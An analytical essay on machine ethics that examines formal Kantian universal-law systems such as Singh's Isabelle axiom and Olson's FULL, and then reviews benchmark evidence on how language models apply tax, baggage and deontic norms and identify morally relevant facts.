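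Kant's own example is a man who needs money and considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he doesn't intend to keep. He has to imagine a world where everyone in need does the same. His maxim fails if he cannot will both it and that world without contradiction, whether or not he would like living there.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of contradiction this is. On the logical reading, the act becomes impossible. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would die out, and nobody could make a false promise. This reading has trouble with killing, because a mother could still kill her crying children to get some sleep however many mothers did the same. On a teleological reading, such acts conflict with purposes all rational agents naturally have, but this requires assuming that agents have those purposes.

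Christine Korsgaard defended a practical reading in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985). On her account, a maxim fails if the act would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim. The borrower wouldn't get his money, because no lender would believe him. The mother has to be alive to get the sleep she wants, and if all mothers killed noisy children, her own mother might have killed her. This reading suits a computer because whether an act still works when everyone does it is a causal question.

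### Three versions of a Kantian machine

The philosopher Thomas Powers was among the first to ask what such a machine would need. In *Deontological Machine Ethics* (2005), he considered a program that checks each maxim for consistency and sorts the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. He worried that the check might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. The borrower's maxim, for example, contains no contradiction without added facts about lenders and trust. Powers suggested supplying subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules, so even a purely formal test needs a knowledge base.

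In a later chapter, Powers (2011), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, distinguished three versions of the test:

- On the first, which he called mere consistency, the machine deduces what to do directly from the facts.
- A commonsense version uses non-monotonic logic, so that special conditions can defeat a maxim that would otherwise stand.
- A coherency version treats adopting a maxim like revising one's beliefs. The new maxim has to fit with those the machine already has.

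Under the coherency version, two machines could give opposite verdicts on the same maxim because they had adopted different maxims earlier. Dyoub and colleagues point out that how the updating would work is also unclear, and that Powers implemented none of the three versions.

*A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Bentzen and Lindner, 2017) calls formalizing the universal law an open problem and turns to another of Kant's principles, that one must never treat a person merely as a means. The paper's program permits an action if everyone used as a means benefits from at least one of the action's goals and is harmed by none. In the false-promise case, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends to keep the money forever. The program forbids this only after a person has marked by hand that the borrowing and the keeping are both bad for Alice, a step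 the universal law test does not need, if it works.

### Lies, jokes and a murderer at the door

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, added the universal law as an axiom to Carmo and Jones's dyadic deontic logic. Benzmüller and colleagues had already written that logic for Isabelle, a theorem prover, and the addition took about 100 lines of code. A maxim in this system has three parts, (C, A, G), which mean "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G". The test then relies on four definitions:

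- An agent wills a maxim if she does A whenever C holds.
- A maxim is effective if G comes about when the agent wills the maxim, and only then.
- A maxim is not universalizable if it is ineffective whenever everyone wills it.
- A well-formed maxim that is not universalizable is prohibited.

The first application addresses an old complaint that Kant's ban on lying would also ban jokes. Korsgaard replied that a joke is meant to amuse, and it can amuse people who don't believe it. Singh defines both lying and joking as knowingly uttering a falsehood, but only the goal of lying requires somebody to believe the falsehood. Singh also assumes that nobody will believe a particular falsehood if everyone utters it, which defeats the liar's goal but not the joker's. Proofs checked in Isabelle show that, under these definitions and assumptions, lying is prohibited and joking is permissible.

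In the harder case, a murderer called Bill knocks at the door and asks whether Sara is at home. She is. Critics of Kant say that his test forbids lying to Bill, because if everyone lied to murderers, murderers would stop believing the answers and search the house anyway. Korsgaard answered in *The Right to Lie* (1986) that Bill must be hiding his plans, and so must assume that you don't know who he is. Even if everyone lied to disguised murderers, each of them would still expect an honest answer. The householder's maxim is really one of lying to a liar, and it passes. (If Bill announces that he has come to kill Sara, Korsgaard thinks the right thing is to refuse to answer.)

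"Lying to a murderer" and "lying to a liar" are both true descriptions of what the householder does. Korsgaard's solution is largely to choose the second description, and she did so before anyone applied a theorem prover to the case.

Isabelle also accepted a proof that this lie is permissible. Singh lists three common-sense assumptions for the proof, including that people don't believe statements they take to be lies. But according to a comment in the code, these assumptions are too weak to generate a prohibition, and the proof doesn't use them. The system therefore hasn't checked Korsgaard's reasoning about disguised murderers.

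### A prohibition on drinking water

The proof about lying has a similar gap. It uses the fact that the maxim is well-formed and that its circumstances hold, but not the definition of a lie or the assumption about trust.

The reason lies in the definition of a well-formed maxim. Singh found that the universal law leads to inconsistency if it covers maxims like "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast", whose circumstances already contain the act and the goal. The definition excludes these by requiring, at every possible world:

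¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A)

Both conditionals have to be false, so for any well-formed maxim, at every world C holds and the agent neither does A nor achieves G. There is therefore no world where the agent wills the maxim, and none where everyone does. This makes "whenever everyone wills it, it is ineffective" automatically true, just as "all the unicorns in this field are lame" is true of a field without unicorns. Every well-formed maxim is therefore prohibited, including "when thirsty, drink water to quench your thirst".

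Singh doesn't draw this consequence, but it follows from the definitions as printed and would apply to well-formed jokes too. Isabelle also proved joking permissible, so the assumptions in that proof presumably contradict the axiom, and a prover can derive anything from a contradiction. The repair looks small. The definition should require that C can hold without A at some world, not at every world. The proofs would then have to be rerun, and the assumption about trust might become necessary.

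This is good evidence for the view that inference is the main difficulty. The description of the lie and the facts about trust were fine, but a misplaced quantifier determined the verdict, even though a theorem prover had checked the system. The prover guarantees that the conclusions follow from the definitions, but not that the definitions capture what the programmer meant.

Singh did test the system, with eight requirements drawn mostly from the literature on Kant:

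1. The universal law adds something to the base logic.
2. Whatever is obligatory for one person is obligatory for everyone.
3. Obligations never contradict each other.
4. A duty to do both A and B amounts to a duty to do A and a duty to do B.
5. Acts that cannot possibly be universalized are prohibited.
6. The logic evaluates maxims and not bare acts.
7. It can prohibit acts that depend on a convention, such as promising.
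8. It can prohibit natural acts, such as killing.

The new system passed all eight tests. A 1976 formalization by the philosopher Moshe Kroy, which Singh also put into Isabelle, passed the first two, and the base logic passed none. The comparison slightly favors the new system because Singh checked it against the tests while writing it. Its eight passes are also not independent, since Singh proves that the fourth requirement implies the third.

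More importantly, none of the eight tests requires the system to identify the maxim in a given situation. They test only the logic, so a perfect score would not show whether the system can describe situations correctly. The tests also never require the system to permit anything, so a logic that prohibited every well-formed maxim would pass the last two.

### Karli's false promise

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to derive the contradiction from principles about willing and causing. The system, called FULL, leaves circumstances out of the maxim and keeps only the act and its purpose. In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and is thinking of promising to repay her friend Jan, with no intention of doing so. The machine has three background facts:

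- B1: Somebody other than Karli wants money to travel.
- B2: A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the one who hears it believes it.
- B3: People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones.

Three of the system's rules matter here. Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite. Whoever wills something also wills what follows from it. And whoever acts for a purpose is committed to the act's being a cause of that purpose. The proof then runs as follows:

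1. Karli wills the universal law of her maxim, that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody.
2. Somebody else wants travel money, so she wills a world where somebody makes a false promise. (from 1 and B1)
3. She therefore wills a world where nobody believes promises to repay. (from 2 and B3)
4. In that world no promise gets anyone travel money, and neither does her false promise to Jan. (from 3 and B2)
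5. She also wills her own maxim, and so wills that her false promise to Jan gets her the money.
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so acting on the maxim is prohibited.

B1 to B3 contain nothing about right and wrong. The moral content is all in the rule that turns a contradiction into a prohibition, which is what one would hope for if moral judgement can happen in the inference. (Even here, the label depends on the designer. Olson writes the universal law as a rule of the proof system, whereas Singh writes it as an axiom, which someone could equally file with the norms.)

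A second proof concerns Karli's plan to murder a rival for a job. If everyone who wanted a job murdered the competition, somebody would murder Karli, and she couldn't keep the job. "Murder" is a thick term, but the proof would hold unchanged with "kill", because it requires only that a candidate who is killed has no secure job.

The purpose of an act also matters. Cutting into a willing patient to save her life would still work if every surgeon did it, so Olson counts the maxim as permissible. A machine given only the norm "do not harm" would need an exception for surgery. Permission is harder to prove than prohibition, because the system must show that no contradiction follows from the facts, whereas a single contradiction is enough to prohibit. In a logic with quantifiers, no program can prove the absence of a contradiction in every case where there is none. Olson adds a default that whatever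 the system cannot prove permissible is impermissible.

The last example yields a duty. Karli decides never to help anyone, so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so under the universal law nobody helps anybody. But people cannot stay alive without some help, and Karli cannot will anything unless she is alive. Olson concludes that she must sometimes help somebody. The literal theorem is that Karli must help somebody in order to have leisure time, because the system counts an act as obligatory for a purpose when omitting it for that purpose is prohibited. This is an odd way to state the duty, and Kant would not have stated it like this.

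### One real false promise

Karli's machine has no record of anyone making a false promise. The following check, which is not in Olson's paper, adds the fact that a stranger called Tom once borrowed money on a false promise to repay it. It then tests an honest maxim, in which Karli wants to borrow from Jan and intends to pay her back.

1. Tom made a false promise to repay. (new fact)
2. Nobody believes promises to repay. (from 1 and B3)
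3. No promise to repay gets anyone travel money. (from 2 and B2)
4. Karli wills her honest maxim, and so wills that her promise to Jan gets her the money.
5. Karli also wills that her promise doesn't get her the money. (from 3)
6. Lines 4 and 5 contradict each other, so her honest promise is prohibited.

Line 5 follows in this system even though Karli surely doesn't want her promise to fail. Willing something includes willing whatever follows from it, and a statement that the facts already prove follows from anything. The original proof uses the same step to bring B1, B2 and B3 into the world Karli wills, so anyone who rejects the step in line 5 must also reject it in the original proof. Without Tom, the honest maxim seems to pass, because B3 causes no trouble if everyone who wants travel money promises honestly. But if even one person in the world cheats, the test counts all honest borrowing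 for travel as wrong.

The universal law of the honest maxim plays no part in those six lines, and it turns out not to be needed in the original proof either. Under Olson's rules, acting on a maxim entails doing the act. If Karli acts on her dishonest maxim, somebody has made a false promise, namely Karli, and B3 and B2 then imply that it won't get her the money. Her maxim contradicts itself before anyone imagines a world of liars. The verdict is right, but the reason is that a single lie destroys all trust, which is neither true nor Kant's point. (The murder proof is better in this respect, because Karli's own crime doesn't threaten her job until others copy it.)

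Olson, crediting Powers, concedes that promising survives occasional false promises and that "all" and "some" cannot express this. Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". If people stop believing promises only when most borrowers make false ones, Tom does no harm. Adding these quantifiers would change the logic, because the machine would need rules for what follows from "most".

But a programmer could also leave the logic alone and rewrite B3 with the quantifiers it already has:

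- B3, revised: People believe promises to repay only if not everyone who wants travel money makes false ones.

Karli's dishonest maxim still fails, this time because of its universal law, and her honest one passes despite Tom. Singh's assumption about trust already has roughly this form. The revision is crude, since lenders would stop lending long before every borrower cheated, and "most" would be more accurate. Still, changing either a fact or the logic removes the error, as it did with the norm about Ruth's broken promise. The false premise seems the better diagnosis, since B3 was false because people do lend money in a world that contains cheats.

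### Which description goes into the test

Everything so far assumes that somebody has already written down the right maxim. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), Elizabeth Anscombe objected that Kant's test is useless unless one stipulates what counts as a relevant description of an action. She thought it had not occurred to Kant that someone might describe a lie as anything other than just a lie.

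Singh gives the example of the maxim "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy ..." If everybody acted on this maxim, only people named John Doe would lie, so trust would survive and the lie would still work. The maxim therefore passes the test, though it obviously shouldn't. Singh treats this as a limitation of the system, because ruling out the name as a condition would require a definition of morally relevant circumstances.

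Olson keeps circumstances out of maxims partly to avoid such tailoring, but one can also tailor the purpose. To universalize a maxim, FULL replaces names with variables, so that "Karli" becomes everyone and "Jan" becomes somebody, but it leaves predicates such as "has travel money" unchanged. A programmer could instead write "has Pitcairn money", after a Pacific island that very few people visit. The universal law would then be that everyone who wants money for a trip to Pitcairn makes a false promise. This maxim fails under the original B3, as does every honest one in a world that contains Tom. The revised B3, which lets honest borrowers' maxims pass, also passes this one, and a version with "most" probably would too, because a handful of liars cannot ruin lending.

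A description can also leave out too much. Olson concedes that if Karli's murder of Jan were entered as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is true, the system might permit it. This is partly because replacing the names turns Jan's cells into "some collection of cells", so the universal law is that everyone who wants a job destroys some cells. Everyone could follow that law by peeling an apple, without endangering anyone's life.

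A description with too little detail leaves out the killing. If the machine instead always used the fullest description available, it would record that Jan dies, but also Karli's name, her shoes and the time of day. Nobody else in the world would ever be in those circumstances or have exactly that purpose, so the universal law would apply to only one person.

In *Acting on Principle* (1975), Onora O'Neill answers that a maxim is the principle the agent really acts on, not just any true description of the action. John Doe would presumably still lie if his name were Richard Roe, so his name is not part of his maxim. This answer is attractive for machine ethics because what someone acts on is a non-moral fact. Engineers might find it easier to establish for a robot than for a person, since they can change the name in the robot's input and see whether its plan changes. But the answer excludes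 a tailored maxim only if it misstates the agent's principle. If a programmer had made the robot lie only when its owner is called John Doe, the name would be part of the robot's real maxim, and the lie would pass the test. O'Neill later took maxims to be the underlying principles that guide an agent's more specific intentions. That might exclude the name, but someone would then have to decide which of the robot's principles is underlying enough to count as its maxim.

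Barbara Herman accepts that people need moral knowledge before they can apply the test. In *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), she calls this knowledge the "rules of moral salience". People learn these rules as they grow up, and the rules make them notice the morally important features of a situation, such as a plan to deceive or injure someone. A machine with such rules would have to mention Jan's death in the maxim but could leave out her rival's name. The rules aren't duties and don't settle what to do. The rule "always record a deception" would apply to both Karli's promise to Jan and the householder's lie to Bill, and the test would still have to distinguish them.

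Olson acknowledges that fixing the description probably takes moral judgement, and that FULL may therefore reduce the moral knowledge people have to encode without removing it. If Herman is right, this knowledge falls well short of a verdict, so the claim that nobody can describe a case without having judged it is too strong. Still, these examples support the representation side more than the inference side. With a suitable maxim and a true version of B3, the false promise takes half a dozen routine steps, while no one has written the rules that would make a machine choose "false promise" over "Pitcairn money". But Singh's misplaced quantifier is a reason not to call the rest easy. We also can't tell from either system how often a machine would choose badly, because people wrote every maxim in both.

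## How well language models apply norms to stated facts

Unlike the two Kantian systems, large language models accept ordinary prose, so researchers can give a model the facts of a case and the relevant rules in English and ask for a verdict. If representation is the main difficulty, a model given the facts and rules should rarely go wrong. Most of the experiments use tax law and similar rules, where researchers can usually establish the correct answer without first settling a moral dispute.

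### Alice's tax bill

Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme created SARA, the best-known test of this kind, in *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (2020). They simplified nine sections of the US tax code so that the sections refer only to one another, and wrote 376 short cases. In 276 cases the question is whether a provision applies, and in the other 100 it is how much tax somebody owes.

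Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, reprint one of the 100. Alice's husband Harold died in February 2016, and she still maintains the house where she lives with their son. In 2017 her gross income was $236,422. She took the standard deduction and paid six farm workers $5,012 each. Her tax for 2017 works out like this:

1. Alice counts as a "surviving spouse", because her husband died within the last two years and she keeps a home for a dependent child. She therefore pays the rates for married couples who file jointly.
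2. The standard deduction and two exemptions take $10,000 off her income, which leaves $226,422.
3. The tax on this is $35,928.50 plus 36% of everything above $140,000, or $67,040.42.
4. As an employer, she also owes 6% of the wages she paid, or $1,804.32.
5. She owes $68,844, ignoring the cents.

No step is difficult, but anyone who misses the first will use the wrong rates in the third. The first step also relies on the default assumption that Alice has not remarried. She would lose her status if she had, and the case doesn't specify whether she has.

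Holzenberger and colleagues translated all the statutes and cases by hand into Prolog, a programming language in which the computer searches for a proof from written facts and rules. The Prolog program answered every question correctly, as they had designed it to. Language models of the time based on BERT, which Google released in 2018, got 48% to 55% of the yes-or-no questions right, when guessing would get 50%. On the tax amounts, they did no better than someone who always answered $11,023. Their scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the statutes, so the models weren't using the law. Three years later, *Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (2023) still left out the 100 tax amounts because GPT-3 was poor at reasoning with such large numbers.

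### Giving the model less to do

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested newer models on the 100 tax-amount cases in three ways, which together come close to component substitution. In the first, the model reads the statutes and the case and works out the amount itself. In the second, it translates the statutes and the facts into Prolog, which does the deduction. In the third, Prolog uses a human translation of the statutes from 2020, so the model translates only the facts. The model is also given the five most similar cases with their correct translations. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the true amount to the nearest dollar.

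| Model | Works out the amount itself | Translates statutes and facts | Translates only the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 | 1 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 | 11 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 | 38 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 39 | 87 |
| o3 | 56 | 75 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 76 | 53 | 86 |

When GPT-5 translated only the facts, its 14 failures must have come from its translations of the cases, because the statutes and the deduction were both correct. When it had to translate the statutes as well, it failed 47 times. Translating the norms seems to have caused more trouble than translating the facts, though 34 of the 47 failures were programs that didn't run properly or took too long, and a misplaced bracket can be enough to stop a program from running. The other 13 gave a wrong amount, fewer than the 24 that GPT-5 got wrong without Prolog.

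The main difficulty also differs between models. When Prolog did the deduction, o3 gave 19 more correct answers, even though it had to do all the translating. This suggests that its reasoning, or at least its arithmetic, had been the weak part. GPT-5 gave 23 fewer correct answers with the same change, and DeepSeek-R1 did best with no help. Jurayj and colleagues noticed that models trained for long reasoning were worse than their ordinary counterparts at imitating the example translations. They suspect that this training teaches a model to imitate the steps that Prolog would carry out anyway.

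### What goes wrong in translation

DeonticBench contains 6,232 tasks on federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, and supplies the rules for each one. Dou and colleagues tested models mainly on "hard" subsets, drawn from tasks that o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed at least once, and this selection makes the scores low. On the 35 hard tasks that ask for a tax amount, GPT-5.2-Codex had the best result, 45.8% (plus or minus roughly 15 points), when it wrote its own Prolog code.

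Their analysis of the errors is more useful than the scores. They took the tasks that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt and compared each faulty Prolog program with a correct one. When the models had no solved examples to imitate, the errors divided as follows:

| Tasks | Wrong rule | Wrong facts | Arithmetic or thresholds | Programming bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax amounts | 35% | 52% | 13% | – |
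| Tax, yes or no | 47% | 42% | 12% | – |
| Baggage fees | 12% | 6% | 75% | 7% |
| Immigration appeals | 77.3% | – | – | 22.7% |
| Housing law | 93.5% | – | – | 6.5% |

In every case, the model wrote down something wrong and Prolog reasoned correctly from it, so none of these is an error of inference in the narrow sense. Dou and colleagues don't give a similar breakdown for models that answered directly, which could also make errors of deduction.

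The categories depend on some debatable choices. "Wrong facts" includes mistakes about filing status, such as treating Alice as single. But her status as a surviving spouse isn't stated in her case. It follows from a section of the tax code, so the mistake could equally count as a failure to apply that section. The same problem arose with the mobility scooter at the park gate. For the immigration appeals, Dou and colleagues had to separate the facts from the appeals office's own analysis. A language model made the first attempt, and people corrected it. They concede that the boundary between facts and analysis depends partly on the instructions they gave.

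Some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable readings of the law. In one housing task, models must decide from two Michigan statutes whether eviction cases are first heard in municipal court. The official answer is "yes", but one of the statutes makes the municipal court a proper place to start only where the district court isn't operating, so "no" is defensible. On the hard housing tasks, models that answered directly scored 17 to 32 on a measure where random guessing would score about 50, which means they mostly gave the opposite of the official answer. This is partly because the tasks were chosen from those that models had failed, and disputable official answers may explain some of the rest.

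The baggage tasks give the clearest evidence about norms. Linda flies Business Class on a $186 ticket with four large suitcases. Two are free, the third costs $150, and the fourth costs $200. Each bag also incurs the higher of an oversize fee and an overweight fee. The free bags may weigh up to 70 pounds and the others only 50, so Linda should count her 54-pound bag as one of the free ones, which cuts its extra fee from $100 to $30. She then pays $1,166.

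Without solved examples, GPT-5.2 wrote a correct program for 2.5% of the hard baggage tasks. With a few examples, it did so for 77.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 5.7% to 85.8%. All the tasks use the same airline's policy, so the models could copy much of the policy in Prolog from a solved example and fill in the new passenger's bags. This suggests that encoding the policy had been their main problem.

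Solved examples lowered o3's score on the hard tax amounts from 44.4% to 15.2%. A tax program usually encodes only the provisions its case needs, so an example from another case may leave out a provision the new case depends on. This makes it more likely that the gains Jurayj and colleagues found came mostly from the complete hand-written statutes. The comparison is loose, however, because their cases included easy ones and they chose examples that resembled each case.

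### Searching the statute

Dou, Jurayj and colleagues (*DAR*, June 2026) tested models on the same hard subsets, but put the statute in a file the model could search and let it run Python for the calculations. With a set of tools called Terminus-KIRA, GPT-5.2's score on the tax amounts rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36% to 54%. Qwen3.5-397B scored highest, at 77%, up from 53% without tools.

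The law and the facts were the same throughout, so these models had failed some cases even though the prompt contained everything they needed. The experiment added searching and calculating at the same time, so it is unclear which helped more.

Tools didn't help every model. The smallest Qwen3.5 model fell from 34% to 11% with them. Some of the losses may be due to slowness, since the openly available models ran out of time in about a quarter of their Terminus-KIRA trials. Even Qwen3.5-397B got only 29% with a simpler set of tools.

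These results are too unstable to rank the models. GPT-5.1 scored 54% without tools in this study but 16% on the same subset two months earlier, a gap too large to be due to chance. The GPT models were also run with reasoning turned off, which may have lowered their scores. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer the leading models, and neither study tests their successors.

### Single steps

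In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) tested individual inferences, without long statutes. In each of their 640 basic problems, the model reads one premise and decides whether a conclusion follows from it. For example, "It is permitted to answer your question" follows from "It is obligatory to answer your question" in standard deontic logic (SDL). GPT-4o, a 2024 model and the best of the five they tested, got 84% right without examples and 97% after seeing one solved example of each pattern.

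Other problems had two premises, such as "All first-year students must submit assignments" and "Mia is a first-year student", from which it follows that Mia must submit assignments. GPT-4o got every problem of this form right. This form is modus ponens, the rule the care robot used to derive its duty to tell the nurse.

GPT-4o was much less reliable in inferring permission from obligation. It got only 57% right without examples, but 100% on the logically equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory". Ozeki and colleagues trace many of the failures to wording. When told that someone must look after their health, GPT-4o would not conclude that they "can choose to" do so, because a choice would make it optional. That is a sensible reading of the English, so the problem is probably that "can choose to" is a poor translation of "permitted". This phrasing is unlikely to explain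 all the failures, since it is one of five that the benchmark uses for permission and GPT-4o got 43% of these problems wrong. In ordinary conversation, "you are permitted to" may also suggest that one is free not to.

The benchmark's standard for a correct inference is debatable in other cases too. Suppose Mia must submit assignments if she is a first-year student, and she isn't one. GPT-4o often accepted the conclusion that she doesn't have to submit any. The benchmark counts this as an error because some other rule might require her to submit them. However, the conclusion is correct under the closed-world assumption.

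The reverse problem arises if we learn that Mia isn't required to submit assignments. The benchmark's answer is that she cannot be a first-year student, but if the rule is defeasible, she may be a first-year student with an exemption. A model that treated its list of norms as complete and open to exceptions would lose marks on both problems. The benchmark also treats the inference in Ross's paradox as invalid, although it is valid in SDL, so its answers don't follow a single logic.

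### The word "must"

A model has to recognise a norm before it can apply it. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) added "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to" to everyday sentences that expressed no obligation, and asked models whether the new sentences expressed one. GPT-4o judged that 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones did. Their illustration is "You should have an umbrella when it rains", which is good advice but not a duty.

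People are sensitive to these words too, though less so. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding them raised human ratings of the everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, and GPT-4o's from 0.10 to 4.90.

A sentence containing "must" is arguably deontic grammatically, so some of GPT-4o's answers may be right. But Park and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", and a yes is hard to defend for the umbrella sentence. They also report that combining solved examples with explicit reasoning reduces the effect.

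GPT-4o made the opposite mistake with real duties, recognising only 6% of them when the sentence had no such word. This mistake could matter more in practice. A care home's handbook might read "staff tell the nurse when a resident refuses an essential medicine". A model that relies on keywords could leave this norm out of the knowledge base and include advice about umbrellas. The verdicts would then be wrong even if every later inference were valid.

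### Inference or memory

A model can also reach the right answer without applying the rule it was given, because it has memorized the case or learned how such cases usually end. *Reframing Tax Law Entailment as Analogical Reasoning* (2024) suggests that results on SARA may depend partly on a model's training data. SARA's simplified statutes reduce this risk somewhat, because their amounts differ from current tax law. A model that applied the real 2017 tax rates would get Alice's bill wrong.

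They don't protect against a model that has memorised SARA itself. The cases and their answers have been public since 2020, and OpenAI used the dataset to advertise GPT-4's reasoning at its launch. GPT-5 made 24 errors, so it had not memorised all the answers, but it may have memorised some. Researchers could test for this by removing the statutes, as in the 2020 check, or by changing a tax rate to see whether the answers change with it.

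Ozeki and colleagues control better for remembered rules by writing each inference with three kinds of content. Some fits common sense, some contradicts it, and some uses invented words, such as "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet", for which a model has no rules to remember. Without examples, GPT-4o got 94% of the basic problems right when they fitted common sense, 87% with invented words, and 72% when they contradicted common sense, as in "It is not obligatory to care for your children". It got every modus ponens problem right with all three kinds of content.

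Memory therefore can't explain most of the model's success on these short problems. Its common-sense beliefs seem to interfere when a stated norm contradicts them, which is a risk for any institution with unusual rules. Smaller models may rely more on familiar content. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79% on common-sense problems but 60% on problems with invented words.

### Is inference easy once the facts are stated?

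When a single norm plainly applied, even a 2024 language model drew the conclusion every time, and Prolog makes no mistakes of deduction from what people write in it. If "inference" means only this narrow task, those who say the difficulty lies in representation are right about inference.

Stating the facts did not remove most of the errors in longer problems. GPT-5 had each taxpayer's circumstances and about 4,400 words of statute in plain English, but still got 24% of the tax bills wrong. To calculate a bill from the facts, a model has to find the relevant provisions, identify where one changes the effect of another, and work out what they require. The largest improvements came when someone had already translated the norms into a form a program could use.

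Nearly all the classified errors in tax, immigration and housing law came from choosing and encoding norms. If that step counts as representation, then representation caused these errors. If it counts as reasoning, they show that reasoning is hard even when the facts are given. Either way, the results refute the simpler idea that once a machine has the facts, the rest is routine.

A model may find the right moral norm more easily than the right tax rule, because a care home has far fewer rules than the tax code. Applying the norm may be harder, because the tax code defines most of its terms, while a care home may never have written down what counts as refusing a tablet. Someone had also already chosen which facts to include in Alice's case, and mentioned her son and her farm workers because they affect her tax. A resident's evening contains hundreds of details that nobody has sorted in advance.

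## How well language models pick out the morally relevant facts

Like Alice's tax case, moral tests for language models usually come with the relevant facts already sorted from the rest. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers on models' ethical competence. All but one of these papers asked for verdicts on cases, but only 23 tested what the survey calls moral sensitivity, the ability to identify which facts of a case matter morally. By its count, only one paper gave models a raw stream of information, from text adventure games, and left them to find the morally relevant details.

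If representation is the main difficulty, models should do worse when they have to pick out the morally relevant facts themselves, whereas if the main difficulty is inference, they should find the right facts but draw the wrong conclusions from them.

### Delphi and the bear

In 2021, a team at the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that answers short moral questions with phrases such as "it's rude". The team trained it on 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). Crowdworkers had made these judgements for earlier datasets on social norms, ordinary morality and prejudice. Delphi's answers seemed to change with morally relevant details. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

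Members of the public soon found that details could also mislead Delphi. It approved of genocide once someone added that the genocide would make everybody happy. Other language models had the same weakness. In 2022, Albrecht and colleagues reversed models' verdicts by rewording cases without changing their moral content.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argued that a program that issues moral judgements also creates and reinforces norms, although Delphi's developers said they were only describing people's moral views. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the developers concluded that Delphi had pervasive biases and little awareness of other cultures, and they favoured hybrid systems that combine learned judgements with explicit principles.

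Delphi's questions were one line long, so whoever typed in the bear and the child had already decided that nothing else mattered.

### Ready-made cases and cluttered ones

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested how much this sorting helps in *Discerning What Matters*. They gave six models from 2024 and early 2025 a short case and asked for up to five morally relevant features, a weight for each, a reason why each matters, a recommended action, and any further information that would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 other people then picked the better answer from pairs of answers to each task.

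The first experiment used 12 published cases. In one, Emma, who reviews gadgets for a large following, receives a product that is poor and "potentially harmful to users". She must decide whether to criticise it publicly or keep quiet and stay on good terms with the company. Kilov and colleagues call such cases pre-highlighted because their writers have left out everything that doesn't matter, used loaded words such as "harmful", and spelled out the dilemma at the end.

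For the second experiment, they prepared 12 new cases with less loaded language and more irrelevant detail. In one, Ethan volunteers for a cat rescue and inspects a home that might take a cat. It is a warm day after rain, a train goes by, and dogs are barking. Boxes and bags cover the floors. The family's three young children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. Ethan reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The question is what, if anything, he should do next. The word "neglect" never appears, so the reader has to notice that the conditions in the home also matter for the children's welfare.

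The published scores are log-odds, β, which convert to a chance of beating the public's answer by the formula 1/(1 + e^−β). For identifying the relevant features, the chances were as follows:

| Model | Ready-made cases | Cluttered cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
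| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

On the cluttered cases, Claude and Gemini also did worse than the public at weighting the features. No model was clearly better or worse than the public at giving reasons for the features it had named, or at drawing a conclusion from them. The representation side would predict this result, since the models did worse at finding the facts but about as well at reasoning from them.

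However, the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The two sets of cases differ in subject as well as clutter, and the researchers collected new human answers for each set, then chose the best one for each case. Better human answers in the second experiment would have lowered every model's score even if the models had done as well as in the first. Professional philosophers, who took part only in the second experiment, did no better than the public. Perhaps their training didn't help, or perhaps the assessors, who were also members of the public, couldn't recognise a better analysis.

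The experiment also did not use component substitution, which would have meant giving the models a correct list of features for a cluttered case and asking them to continue from there. The assessors judged the reasons "in light of the features" each answer had named, so a model that overlooked the children could still get full credit for good reasons about the cat.

### Clutter without the change of wording

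A year later, several of the same researchers reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity in settings that range from personal relationships to dealings with outsiders. The researchers then added noise by putting an unrelated short story before the case, irrelevant details inside it, or an old chat history around it.

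A model with moral sensitivity should name much the same features with and without the noise. To check this, a program converts both lists into vectors and measures how close they are in meaning, so nobody has to decide which features are correct. The test deliberately does not compare the models with humans. Noise changed how many features the models listed, but all eight passed because their lists stayed above the team's similarity threshold.

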